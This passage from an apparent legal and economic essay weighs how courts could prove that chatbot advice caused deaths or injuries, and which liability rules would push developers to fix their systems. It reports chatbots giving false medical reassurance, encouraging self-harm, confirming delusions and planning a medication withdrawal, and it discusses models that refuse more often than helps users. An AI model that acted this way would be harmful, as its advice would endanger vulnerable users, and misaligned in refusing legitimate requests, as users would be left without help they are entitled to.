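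By contrast, *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* reports that models wrongly treated emergencies as non-emergencies in 0% to 2% of trials, depending on the prompt. The study included only two emergency cases, and most of the models' errors were overly cautious. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that part of the measured failure is due to the test's format. In a lawsuit, the solution is to rerun the claimant's own conversation, because an average from other people's cases could be wrong by a factor of 25 or more.

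### Do people follow AI advice?

Many people consult chatbots when an answer could change what they do. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% (about 13% of all adults) said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

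The most relevant large trial comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

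People did not become much more careful when more was at stake. Over 60% said they had followed advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes, and 62% said they had followed advice when the problem was very severe. Giving the model personal information raised the overall share who followed advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers found no link between sycophancy in general and following advice, though an exploratory analysis linked flattery to higher rates of following it.

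The 75.6% measures how many people acted in line with the advice, including those who would have done the same thing anyway. A court needs to know how many acted as they did because of the advice. In the blood-clot example, 60% of the users who receive false reassurance stay at home, and a survey would count all of them as having followed the advice. But 20% of these users would have stayed at home even after sound advice, so the reassurance kept only 40% at home.

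The control group shows how large this difference could be. Among these participants, who had only chatted about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. We can't subtract one figure from the other, because taking up watercolours is a different kind of decision from seeing a doctor. But the 59.5% figure suggests that many people will say they followed advice when asked. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on participants' own reports.

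The trial also tested mostly good advice. Its software removed potentially harmful answers before participants saw them, and the researchers estimate that fewer than 1% of participants would otherwise have received one. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The researchers changed the model's instructions after noticing during a pilot that it sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations. Such precautions are responsible, but they mean that trials leave out the behaviour that families are suing over.

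The DeepMind trial is relevant to Winters's claim that months of conversation isolated him. It compared chatbots that remembered earlier sessions, or had information from a survey, with one that had neither. How useful participants found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Seeking advice from the AI could also affect how willing people said they were to seek advice from humans. But participants discussed assigned topics for five days, which is very different from talking to a chatbot for months while worried about an illness.

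*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) comes closer to the comparison a court has to make, because it recorded what each physician thought before seeing the AI's answer. Physicians whose own answer was right followed wrong AI advice 35% of the time. They followed it 65% of the time when it came with a source they thought supported it, and 8% of the time when it did not.

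Those last two figures may overstate the effect of the citations, because a physician who already found the advice convincing may have been more inclined to think the source supported it. Doctors answering test questions also differ from frightened patients, who know less medicine but have more to lose. Still, the study shows that wrong advice can quite often change a correct decision, and that how a system presents its answer may matter a great deal.

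Evidence about what the public does is harder to find. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review covering 96 public uses of chatbots for seeking health information, found that most articles evaluated the chatbots' answers or reported users' perceptions and self-reported use, and that there was little evidence about observed behaviour.

No ethics committee would let researchers falsely reassure people with real clots. Researchers could use invented symptoms instead, but participants who say they would call an ambulance might not do so in a real emergency. It would be better to randomly assign real users to two versions of a model that both seem safe, and compare how many seek care. Researchers could also study what happens when a developer replaces a model, since millions of people start receiving different answers on the same day. Both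 methods would require some link to medical records, as well as data from developers, who may have reasons not to collect it.

### The log as a before-and-after record

A user may say what he plans to do both before and after the bad advice, so a chat log can sometimes provide the kind of before-and-after comparison for one person that the study of physicians provided for its participants. The log helps the developer if the user wrote at the start that he refused to see another doctor.

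In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes making the log the main evidence in cases about AI agents, so that courts can find where an interaction went wrong. Yao distinguishes cases where the AI follows a person's instructions from those where the person follows the AI's. But even a complete log may not show why the user did what he did next. For example, he might have stopped typing because the answer satisfied him or because his wife told him not to worry.

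Phone records, location data and relatives can fill some of these gaps, but they help much less when the user lived alone and never said what he intended to do.

### Would a different decision have changed the outcome?

Doctors can estimate fairly well how much treatment improves a patient's chance of surviving a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In a small British trial that Barritt and Jordan published in 1960, five of the 19 patients who went without anti-clotting drugs died of an embolism, compared with none of the 16 who received them. The trial is too old and too small to give a precise figure for a modern patient, and nobody could ethically repeat it.

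More recent studies compare patients treated earlier with patients treated later. In a 2010 study of 400 patients at an American hospital, Smith and colleagues found that 4.4% of those who received the anti-clotting drug heparin in the emergency department died within 30 days, compared with 15.3% of those who received it only after admission. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the probability of causation for a patient who died after later treatment would be 71%.

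Patients who were treated early may have differed from those treated late. Doctors may be slower to treat patients whose symptoms are confusing or who are already at risk of bleeding, and those patients might do worse even with prompt treatment. Studies of hospital patients also miss everyone who died at home, so they can understate the danger of waiting. An expert can partly allow for these problems by using the claimant's age, scans and medical history. The resulting estimate will be a range based on data from real patients.

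There is no such starting point for suicide or delusion. A doctor can describe the usual course of an untreated clot, but there is no usual course for a person in distress who talks to a chatbot that validates despair. Researchers can't assign people to such a chatbot. Even a trial of two apparently safe chatbots would have to be very large, because suicide is rare, at about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year in the United States. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a trial would need to follow roughly 170,000 people in each group for a year.

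### Chatbots and mental health

Trials can look at more common problems instead. Luettgau and colleagues found that 6% to 8% of participants crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, or got noticeably worse, between the two sessions. The rate was similar whether people had discussed personal problems or hobbies. This is reassuring about a single filtered conversation with an ordinary member of the public. It is weak evidence about a teenager who talks to a chatbot every night, and the researchers warn against applying it to vulnerable people over long periods.

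Longer studies have more worrying results but weaker designs. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Of the 1,182 people who completed the initial survey, only 439 completed another about a year later. The researchers corrected statistically for this loss, but no correction can fully recover the experience of people who stopped answering, some of whom may have been the worst affected.

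The larger difficulty is confounding, which occurs when something else affects both who uses a product and who comes to harm. People who are lonely or becoming ill may turn to chatbots more, so heavy users could have worse mental health even if chatbots had no effect on them. This can badly mislead a court, as an invented example shows. Suppose people at high risk have a 2% chance of a mental health crisis in a year and everyone else has a 0.1% chance, regardless of how much they use chatbots.

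| | 10,000 heavy users | 10,000 light users |
|---|---|---|
| People at high risk | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Crises among them (2%) | 60 | 20 |
| Other people | 7,000 | 9,000 |
| Crises among them (0.1%) | 7 | 9 |
| All crises | 67 | 29 |

The heavy users have 2.3 times as many crises. A court that applied the doubling rule would calculate a 57% probability of causation and award full damages, even though the chatbot in this example harmed nobody. If researchers compared high-risk people only with other high-risk people, the difference would disappear. But they can do this only if they know who was at high risk beforehand, and a survey may not detect an illness that is just beginning.

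In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026), the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson predicts that companies will first argue that excessive AI use was a symptom of an independent mental illness. He compares this to the long debate over whether cannabis causes psychosis, and expects experts to dispute causation case by case because there is little robust research.

A suicide after a conversation with a chatbot is not enough to show that the conversation caused it, because so many vulnerable people use chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so that was more than a million people a week. Some of them would have died by suicide even if every answer had been excellent. Confounding can also hide a real harm,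 for example if the people whom a chatbot hurts most soon stop using it.

Random assignment removes confounding because chance decides who gets which chatbot. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI, led by Cathy Mengying Fang, published a four-week trial of 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but because participants chose how long to talk, the trial could not show whether heavy use caused loneliness or the reverse.

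*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned participants to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for 21 days. This design suits detecting an effect on loneliness or self-esteem, though three weeks may be too short for the kind of dependence that the lawsuits describe. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, reports on longer-term studies at the AI Security Institute in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. This pattern resembles addiction, but the finding concerns attachment, and a court would still have to find a causal link between attachment and a death.

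### How the evidence compares with toxic torts

In some ways, people who sue over AI advice have better evidence than people who sue over chemicals. Enid Costello's family had to reconstruct how much asbestos she had breathed in a factory decades earlier. A chat log records every word of the advice and the minute it arrived. Bad advice about a blood clot also causes harm within days or weeks, so researchers need not wait 30 years for results.

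Developers can run experiments to measure the effect of AI advice. Software companies routinely show different versions of a product to different users, so a company that thinks a new version handles chest pain better could release it to half its users first and count how many in each group seek care. Toxicologists can't run such experiments on asbestos, because nobody may deliberately expose people to it.

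Unlike asbestos, which did not change between 1966 and 1984, a chatbot can change several times in a year. The AI Security Institute's trial, published in November 2025, used a version of GPT-4o that was by then 18 months old. A court hearing a case about a 2026 model will have to decide whether the results still apply.

Researchers can reduce this problem by studying answers instead of models. If they measure how people respond to being told that groin pain is "not something dangerous", the result should remain useful whichever model gives that answer. It will still go out of date as people's trust in AI changes. What a person has read has little effect on how their lung cells react to a fibre, but someone who has just read about the Winters case might ignore a reassurance that would have kept him at home a year earlier.

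### What can be measured now

The effects of harmful recommendations are the easiest to measure. In the Wan case, the log should show whether ChatGPT designed the schedule for stopping the lamotrigine, and leftover pills or a blood test might show whether she followed it. Neurologists have studied what happens when patients stop taking epilepsy drugs. The family would still have to show that she would not have stopped anyway, but if she followed a detailed schedule step by step, that would be good evidence.

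When an AI system gives false reassurance, experts can test its answers and estimate the benefit of earlier treatment, but they can only roughly guess how users would have responded to sound advice. A small error in that guess can decide a case. In the blood-clot example, 20% of users would wait even after sound advice, which gives a 53% probability of causation for a victim who waited after reassurance. If the true share were 23%, the probability would fall to 49% and the family would lose under the ordinary test. If the share could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the probability would range from 67% to 40%, and a proportional award from about $667,000 to $400,000. No published trial has measured this share precisely enough to settle the figure, so personal evidence about the victim will usually matter more.

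Experts can measure how often a model's output encourages self-harm, but not how much that encouragement raises the risk of death. Any percentage a court assigned in the Raine or Habib case would therefore have almost no basis. Under Pressman's proposal, such a case would go back to the ordinary test, and a jury would have to decide it from the record of one person's life, as the jury did in K.G.M.'s case.

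## Which rule gives developers the right reason to take care?

Economists who study liability mostly judge a rule by how it changes defendants' behavior. A rule that compensates some families whose harm wasn't caused by the AI's advice may still save lives if it leads developers to fix their systems.

Shavell built the standard model of this problem in the early 1980s. Taking care costs money and reduces the harm a company can expect to cause, so it is worthwhile for society when it costs less than the harm it prevents. The company itself compares the cost of care with the damages it would avoid paying. The two comparisons give the same answer if the company expects to pay damages equal to the harm it causes.

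With a 50% threshold, a developer may expect to pay much less than the harm it causes. In one of Shavell's examples, natural causes create a 30% risk of a $1,000 loss, and a company adds another 10 percentage points, which it could cut to 8 by taking care. Half of the accidents it causes can be identified as its own. The others look like natural accidents, and the probability that the company caused any given one is only 20%, so it never pays for them. Taking care would prevent $20 of harm on average but save the company only $10 in damages. If care costs $15, the company won't take it, although society would gain.

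The threshold can also lead to too much care, because a small improvement may lower the probability of causation from just above 50% to just below it. If chat logs prove who waited in the blood-clot example, the probability is 53% and the developer owes $150 million. The developer then adds a line to the reassuring answer, which persuades 70 more users to go to hospital. This prevents 14 deaths and lowers the probability to just under 50%, so the developer owes nothing. It would be willing to pay almost $150 million for this change, which prevents $14 million of harm. After that, it would have no financial reason to prevent the other 66 excess deaths.

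Proportional liability has no such jump. The algebra is short in van Velthoven and van Wijck (2009), in *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation*. Let p0 be the background risk, pA the risk that the careless party adds, and H the loss. The careless party pays the fraction pA/(p0 + pA) of the loss whenever the harm occurs, and the harm occurs with probability p0 + pA:

expected payment = (p0 + pA) × pA/(p0 + pA) × H = pA × H

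The background risk cancels out, so the party expects to pay only for the risk it added. In the blood-clot example, this is 8% of $1 million, or $80,000 per user and $80 million for the thousand users.

Van Velthoven and van Wijck find that this result is secure when separate risks add up, but less so when two parties' faults increase or reduce each other's effects, especially if the parties act together or one after the other. A developer that releases a flawed model and a hospital that later adapts it carelessly could be such a pair.

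### What the developer would spend on a fix

Suppose a fix would make the advisory system give all 1,000 users sound advice. It would prevent 80 deaths, worth $80 million at the example's value of $1 million each. A fix that costs $50 million is therefore worth making, and one that costs $120 million is not. (With a higher value for each death, the $120 million fix could be worthwhile too, but the damages would also rise.)

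The table assumes that the developer is liable for any false reassurance, however hard it was to prevent, and owes nothing after making the fix.

| Rule | Developer pays without a fix | Makes the $50 million fix? | Makes the $120 million fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, no proof of who waited | $0 | No | No |
| Ordinary test, with proof of who waited | $150 million | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of chance, subtraction formula | $13.6 million | No | No |
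| Proportional liability | $80 million | Yes | No |
| Full liability for a raised risk | $170 million | Yes | Yes |

Only proportional liability leads the developer to the right decision about both fixes. The ordinary test would do as well if families could also prove who would have gone to hospital on sound advice, because the total would then be $100 million. Judges created loss of chance partly to stop careless doctors from escaping liability, but under the subtraction formula the developer would not spend even $14 million to prevent 80 deaths.

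Making a developer pay for harm it did not cause does not always lead to too much care. The $120 million fix appeals to the developer because it ends all liability. Suppose instead that the developer had to pay for every user who died of a clot, whatever advice the user had received. It would owe $170 million without the fix and $90 million with it. The fix would therefore save it $80 million, the value of the harm prevented, and it would decide correctly. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) explains that, under strict liability, having to pay for harm that care cannot prevent does not distort decisions about care, but it can crush the activity itself. A developer that owed $90 million however good its advice was might stop answering questions about symptoms.

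Some courts will not award partial damages. Shavell shows that no single threshold of probability is always best for these courts. When the probability of causation is 47%, such a court can charge the developer either nothing or $170 million. If it charges nothing, the developer makes no fixes. If it charges $170 million, the developer makes every fix that costs less than that, including wasteful ones that cost more than $80 million. Full liability is therefore the better choice if most of the available fixes are cheap, even though each family's own claim falls short of 50%.

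This reasoning conflicts with David Kaye's defence of the 50% threshold, which is that it minimizes the money courts wrongly award or withhold. Shavell replies that such errors matter mainly through their consequences. In his view, people care much more about whether a company exposes them to a carcinogen, and whether they are compensated if they fall ill, than about whether some company has paid for a harm it did not cause. He accepts that it seems unfair to make anyone pay for a harm they probably did not cause, but thinks this matters less when the defendant is a large firm and an insurer often pays.

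### Faults that recur

The legal scholars Saul Levmore and Daniel Farber both wrote in 1990 about a problem they called recurring misses. Ben-Shahar illustrates it with a manufacturer that is 40% likely to have caused any given injury. Under a 50% threshold, the manufacturer is never liable, so it has no reason to take care.

An AI developer is in the same position if false reassurance about clots always produces a probability of 47%, because every such case will turn out the same way. The developer may also be able to predict this by testing its own model and counting the answers.

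A large developer's total liability can still be correct if some of its faults have a probability of causation above 50% and others below. In Pressman's example, two faults are each followed by 100 deaths, and the probability that the fault caused each death is 40% for the first and 60% for the second. But under the ordinary test, the developer would spend up to $100 million to prevent the 60 deaths from the second fault and nothing to prevent the 40 from the first. Engineers fix one fault at a time, so a correct total doesn't give the developer the right incentive to fix each fault.

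Shavell thought proportional liability was most attractive for environmental and health risks, where doubt about the cause is common. In an ordinary accident the cause is seldom in real doubt, so the threshold causes few problems, and proportional liability would bring more lawsuits and more expensive trials. Medical advice from a chatbot seems to belong with the environmental and health risks, because it is nearly always uncertain what the user would have done without it.

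### When a careful developer pays nothing

The results change if the developer is liable only for negligence. Suppose courts hold that reasonable care requires only the fixes that cost less than the harm they prevent. A developer that leaves out the $120 million fix is then not negligent, so it pays no damages under any of the rules and has no reason to make that fix.

A developer that leaves out the $50 million fix is negligent and would owe the amounts in the table. It makes the fix if it would otherwise owe $80 million, $150 million or $170 million, but not if it would owe nothing or $13.6 million.

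Under negligence, damages that are too high need not cause excessive care, but damages that are too low still cause too little. A developer facing $170 million in damages for $80 million of harm can avoid paying any of it by spending $50 million on care. Any rule that would make the developer pay more than $50 million therefore works equally well here, which weakens the economic objection to full liability and the economic case for proportional liability. Full liability is still open to the objection that $90 million would go to families whom the developer did not harm, but the developer never pays that money if the threat of liability makes it take care.

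### When courts set the standard wrongly

This result depends on courts knowing which fixes are reasonable. Jurors judge a developer's decision after someone has died, and almost any fix can look obvious in hindsight. *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability* (Stremitzer and Tabbach, 2014) compares several rules when courts may misjudge which fixes are reasonable and defendants may be unable to pay. The paper leaves out the 50% threshold because that rule can fail even when neither problem arises.

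Suppose a court wrongly decides that the developer should have made the $120 million fix. Under full liability, the developer makes the fix to avoid $170 million in damages, even though the fix costs $40 million more than the harm it prevents. Under proportional liability, it owes only the $80 million of harm that its shortfall caused, so it pays the damages, and the excessive standard does not lead to wasteful spending. Stremitzer and Tabbach find that the two rules lead to the same care when the standard is correct or too low.

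They also compare proportional liability for negligence with strict liability. Proportional liability does at least as well if courts set the standard of care correctly or too high. If courts set it too low, either rule may be better. For example, a court might decide that the developer did not have to make even the $50 million fix. The developer would then not make it under any form of negligence liability, but would under strict liability.

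Stremitzer and Tabbach think courts and regulators are more likely to demand too much care than too little. The law professor Gabriel Weil expects the opposite mistake with AI. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) predicts that courts will ask whether a company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have offered the system at all. Both views could be right about different cases. Jurors who have read a chatbot's messages to a teenager who then died may well demand too much, while a judge deciding how often a model can acceptably misjudge a swollen leg might defer to what other developers do.

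### Developers that cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it owns. If a start-up that sells a health app has assets of $30 million, no threat of damages will make it spend $50 million on a fix, because it would rather go bankrupt. With assets of $60 million, it would have more to lose than the fix costs, so it would make the fix under either full or proportional liability, even though it could not pay the damages in full under either. Stremitzer and Tabbach suggest that lawmakers could calculate the minimum assets a company needs to have this incentive, and require it to hold that much capital or insurance. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) also discusses compulsory insurance for companies that train and deploy advanced AI.

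Stremitzer and Tabbach think courts should refuse to hear evidence of what caused an individual harm, even when it is free to obtain, because without it they have to use proportional liability. This makes some sense for a small firm facing one claim. Suppose the firm has $500,000, and the probability that its fault caused a $1 million loss is 47%. If courts always learned the cause, the firm would face a 47% chance of losing its $500,000, an average loss of $235,000. Under proportional liability it would pay about $471,000 for certain. But in the blood-clot example the developer would owe $80 million either way, because perfect evidence would identify 80 victims at $1 million each. With so many victims, barring the evidence doesn't improve the developer's incentive, and it sends money to the wrong families.

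Yale's Ketan Ramakrishnan is more concerned about disasters that could bankrupt even the largest developers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) suggests the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes.

| Cost of programme | Remaining risk of disaster | Average harm to society | Average loss to the developer if liable |
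|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The $200 million programme is easily the best for society. Under strict liability, the developer's total costs for the three programmes, including its own average loss, are $60 million, $75 million and $205 million, so it chooses the cheapest. Under negligence, a careful developer keeps its assets even if the disaster happens. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives it a significant incentive to adopt the two better programmes.

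On these figures, the argument works only for the $50 million programme. If courts accept that programme as reasonable care, the developer's total cost is $50 million, compared with $60 million for the cheapest programme. If courts insist on the $200 million programme, the developer is better off being careless and risking bankruptcy. A negligence rule helps, but no liability rule can make a company take account of losses far larger than its assets.

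Bad medical advice usually harms people one at a time, and a large developer could pay $170 million. Insolvency is more of a problem with small companies that build health products on other companies' models.

### Advice that also saves lives

So far, the developer's decisions have affected only the number of deaths from false reassurance. But an advisory system may also send people to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home.

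Suppose that with no advisory system, 500 of the 1,000 people with clots would go to hospital and 500 would wait, and 150 of the 1,000 would die. A developer offers a system that gives 900 of the 1,000 sound advice and falsely reassures the other 100. Of the 900, 81 die, and of the 100, 17 die, for a total of 98 deaths. The system has saved 52 lives on balance, but it would have saved eight more if it had never given false reassurance. Suppose nobody yet knows how to make it more accurate.

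If the developer has to pay for false reassurance without proof of fault, it owes $8 million under proportional liability and $17 million under full liability. If it earns only $5 million from answering health questions, it will withdraw the system under either rule, and 52 more people will die. Under negligence, it owes nothing because it could not have done better, so it keeps the system running.

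Families sue over the deaths, but nobody pays the developer for the lives it saved. The 52 people who survived because of its advice may not know that it saved them. Ramakrishnan thinks this is a powerful objection to strict liability, which makes a company bear all the costs of an activity when it receives only part of the benefit. The objection is especially strong for AI models that do many jobs, because more of their benefits are likely to go to people who pay little or nothing for them.

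Strict liability may also change how a model answers particular questions, such as those about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Ramakrishnan argues that if a developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse far more often than is good for users. Someone who gets no answer and takes a dangerous dose by mistake has little prospect of suing. The developer might also leave the consumer market and sell to businesses instead, whose employees are less likely to be in crisis when they use its product.

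An activity may be worth continuing even if it cannot pay for the damage it does. An old reply is that it ought to stop, and an English judge said much the same about a dangerous machine in *Powell v Fall* (1880). But a company's income is a poor measure of its product's value if the company cannot charge for most of the benefit. Ramakrishnan gives the example of vaccines, which manufacturers have probably withdrawn or underproduced because they feared liability.

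Ramakrishnan reports that Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and have governments subsidise the benefits. In the example, a general subsidy of a few million dollars would keep the system running, but it would not affect the decision about doses, because the developer would receive it whether the model answered or refused. To change that decision, the government would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances. Ramakrishnan finds it hard to imagine an agency doing this well, and that seems right. Negligence does not remove the problem either, since courts make mistakes and even a successful defence costs money, though judges can dismiss weak claims early.

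Bad advice can occasionally save lives, which affects the percentage a court should use. In the earlier variation where reassurance saved six users and caused 86 deaths, a court applying proportional liability would charge the developer $86 million, with no credit for the six users saved, although deaths rose by only 80. To give the developer the right incentive, the court should use the ordinary formula's 47%, even though it understates each family's probability of causation.

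### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil argues for strict liability mainly because courts in negligence cases examine too little of what a company does. If someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has to consider such questions itself. It also knows much more about its own systems than a judge does and can act on that knowledge without waiting for experts to agree on how dangerous AI is.

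In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, for which the law already imposes strict liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has published a model bill that would hold developers of such systems strictly liable. The bill would allow class actions and stop companies from using waivers or forced arbitration to avoid claims.

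The blood-clot example gives Weil some support. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the errors that remain, even if its system does more harm than good. If only 100 of the 1,000 people would have waited without a system, a system that led many more to wait could cause more deaths than it prevented. A careful developer would still have no financial reason to withdraw it.

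Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the decision to release a dangerous product as negligent in itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended its model's dangerous behaviour as impossible to predict or prevent; the developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan's argument is convincing for a chatbot that encourages suicide, but less so for a health chatbot that does slightly more harm than good, because a court would have to estimate the health chatbot's total effect on everyone who used it.

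Weil's argument is also strongest for people who never chose to use the system. Users harmed by an AI system can switch to a competitor, but a stranger whose identity it steals has no such influence over the developer. Weil accepts that pressure from users is weak when harm is hard to detect. It is very weak when an AI system gives false reassurance, because a bereaved family often cannot tell whether the advice made any difference.

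For the same reason, strict liability would do little for the families at 47%, who would still have to prove that the advice caused the death. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it. The bill would apply only if neither the user nor a company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen what it did. A nurse who gave the same false reassurance would be liable only if it had caused the death, so the families would face the same difficulty under the bill.

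Some versions of strict liability could make causation harder to prove. When the law makes someone pay just for carrying on a dangerous activity, it is natural to compare what happened with what would have happened without that activity. Of the 1,000 people with clots, 150 would die with no advisory system and 170 with one that falsely reassured them all. The probability that the system caused any one death would be 20/170, or 12%, instead of 47%. Under proportional liability the developer would pay $20 million, so it would not make the $50 million fix that prevents 80 deaths.

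### Clear fault and doubtful causation

Another of Weil's arguments for strict liability concerns faults that occur before a system reaches the public, such as a skipped safety test. It can be very hard to prove that the missing test would have led to different advice, and under strict liability the claimant would no longer have to.

Ramakrishnan accepts the difficulty is real, but argues that courts have often relaxed the proof of causation when the ordinary rules would defeat a class of deserving claims. The heeding presumption is one example. Another is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a woman received twice the maximum dose of a drug and later died of a lung disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

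Judges are especially willing to do this when the fault is clear. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a crewman was last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing, and the ship's captain did not turn back to search for him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court ordered full damages. Ramakrishnan points out that a jury usually gives one verdict on breach and causation together, so strong evidence of breach can make up for weak evidence of causation.

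He expects the same in AI cases, for example when a child who was already mentally ill dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot. He thinks that if courts adopted strict liability, judges might still be influenced, without admitting it, by how badly the developer had behaved. They might also become stricter about causation and dismiss more claims.

This leniency gives developers fairly good incentives because it in effect imposes full liability for a raised risk when the fault is obvious. Full liability leads developers to take wasteful care mainly when a court has set the standard of care too high, which is least likely when the fault is obvious. If a developer ignored repeated reports that its chatbot was telling people with symptoms of a clot to stay at home, the threat of a $170 million bill would push it to make a fix it should have made anyway.

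Ramakrishnan would also make fault easier to prove in such cases. If a chatbot encourages suicide or confirms a user's delusions, a jury could infer from that behaviour alone that the developer was negligent. The developer could still try to show that it had taken care. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis would not justify the same inference. Similarly, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different uses of AI, and different harms from it, call for different liability rules.

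Neither kind of leniency would do much about a less obvious fault, such as a model that is slightly too reassuring about leg pain. Even if a fix was worth its cost, the developer's failure to make it would not look outrageous to a jury, and the probability of causation might never exceed 50%. The ordinary test would then give the developer no reason to make the fix, however many people used the model, but proportional liability would if a court could estimate that probability.

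## Does liability work this way in practice?

A causation rule affects a developer's decisions only if people sue. If one family in ten sued in the blood-clot example, the developer would pay about $8 million under proportional liability and $17 million under full liability. Under either rule, it would not make the $50 million fix that prevents 80 deaths.

The figure of one in ten is invented, but patients do rarely sue over medical injuries. According to *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law*, such injuries are common and only a small fraction lead to payment. Negligence is hard for patients to detect, and some sue just to find out whether it occurred. A family can read the AI's advice if they find the chat log on a dead relative's phone, but they have no reason to suspect the advice if they never open the account.

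### Claims that cost more than they are worth

American lawyers who represent injured people usually take a share of the award as their fee and advance the cost of experts, so they turn down claims that will not cover their costs. A chatbot case may need both a medical expert and an AI expert. Suppose one case costs $150,000 to take to trial, while 170 similar cases cost $3 million together, or about $17,600 each. The table shows what would be left for the claimant and the lawyer if the claim succeeded.

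| Claim | Award | Left after suing alone | Left after a pooled case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury worth $60,000, proportional award at 47% | $28,200 | −$121,800 | $10,600 |
| Death, loss of chance by subtraction | $80,000 | −$70,000 | $62,400 |
| Death, proportional award at 47% | $470,600 | $320,600 | $452,900 |

Only the third claim is worth bringing alone, and perhaps not even that one. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that more than 70% of lawsuits against American doctors lead to no payment. A family with a 30% chance of winning $470,600 would receive about $141,000 on average, which is less than the cost of the case.

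Proportional liability could also discourage people who would sue today. Someone with a $200,000 injury and a 70% probability of causation can recover the full $200,000 under the ordinary test. A proportional award of $140,000 would not cover the costs.

Pooling claims solves this problem in theory, but American courts have been reluctant to allow class actions for personal injuries. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), the US Supreme Court rejected a class settlement of asbestos claims, partly because the members' circumstances differed too much. The circumstances of chatbot users differ at least as much. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a proposed class action that a mother filed against OpenAI in October 2026 over its collection of children's data. Her claim suits a class action better than a claim about advice would, because it doesn't depend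 on what each child would have done if the chatbot had answered differently.

One judge handles the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* together, so the families can share evidence about how OpenAI designed and tested its models. But each family still has to prove causation for itself, and that may be the most expensive part of the case.

### How jurors treat a threshold

The rules also depend on jurors applying them as written. In a November 2026 experiment, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested whether mock jurors change their findings when they learn that a small change in those findings has a large financial effect. The experiment's thresholds were for shares of fault, not the probability of causation. In some American states, for example, victims who bear half or more of the fault receive nothing.

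The researchers recruited 199 Americans online and showed each of them two of four invented accidents involving generative AI. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI system, the company that deployed it and the person who used it. They then learned that an AI system cannot be legally at fault, and divided the fault again. In the last stage, about two thirds learned about a rule with a threshold, and the rest only about rules without one. A calculator converted everyone's percentages into dollars.

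Few people crossed a threshold. Those who had learned about one did so in 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among those who had not. Nine of the first group's ten crossings helped the victim. No single rule had a clear effect, but the four rules together shifted the findings towards victims by about four percentage points.

None of the people who crossed the threshold and gave reasons mentioned the money. One raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, exactly the figure needed to make it liable for the whole loss, after assuming the company had promised to keep data safe, though the scenario contained no such promise. Another cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and kept the same explanation.

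This is modest evidence that jurors mostly follow the rules. The participants decided alone, with no real claimant present, and many started too far from the threshold to be tempted to adjust their findings. Best and Donohue found in 2012 that real juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where that would end the claim. Those states may differ in other ways, so the difference does not prove that jurors were adjusting their findings.

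Jurors do not have to state a probability when they decide causation, so a sympathetic juror has even less need to adjust anything. Some families will therefore win when the probability of causation is below the threshold, and some will lose when it is above.

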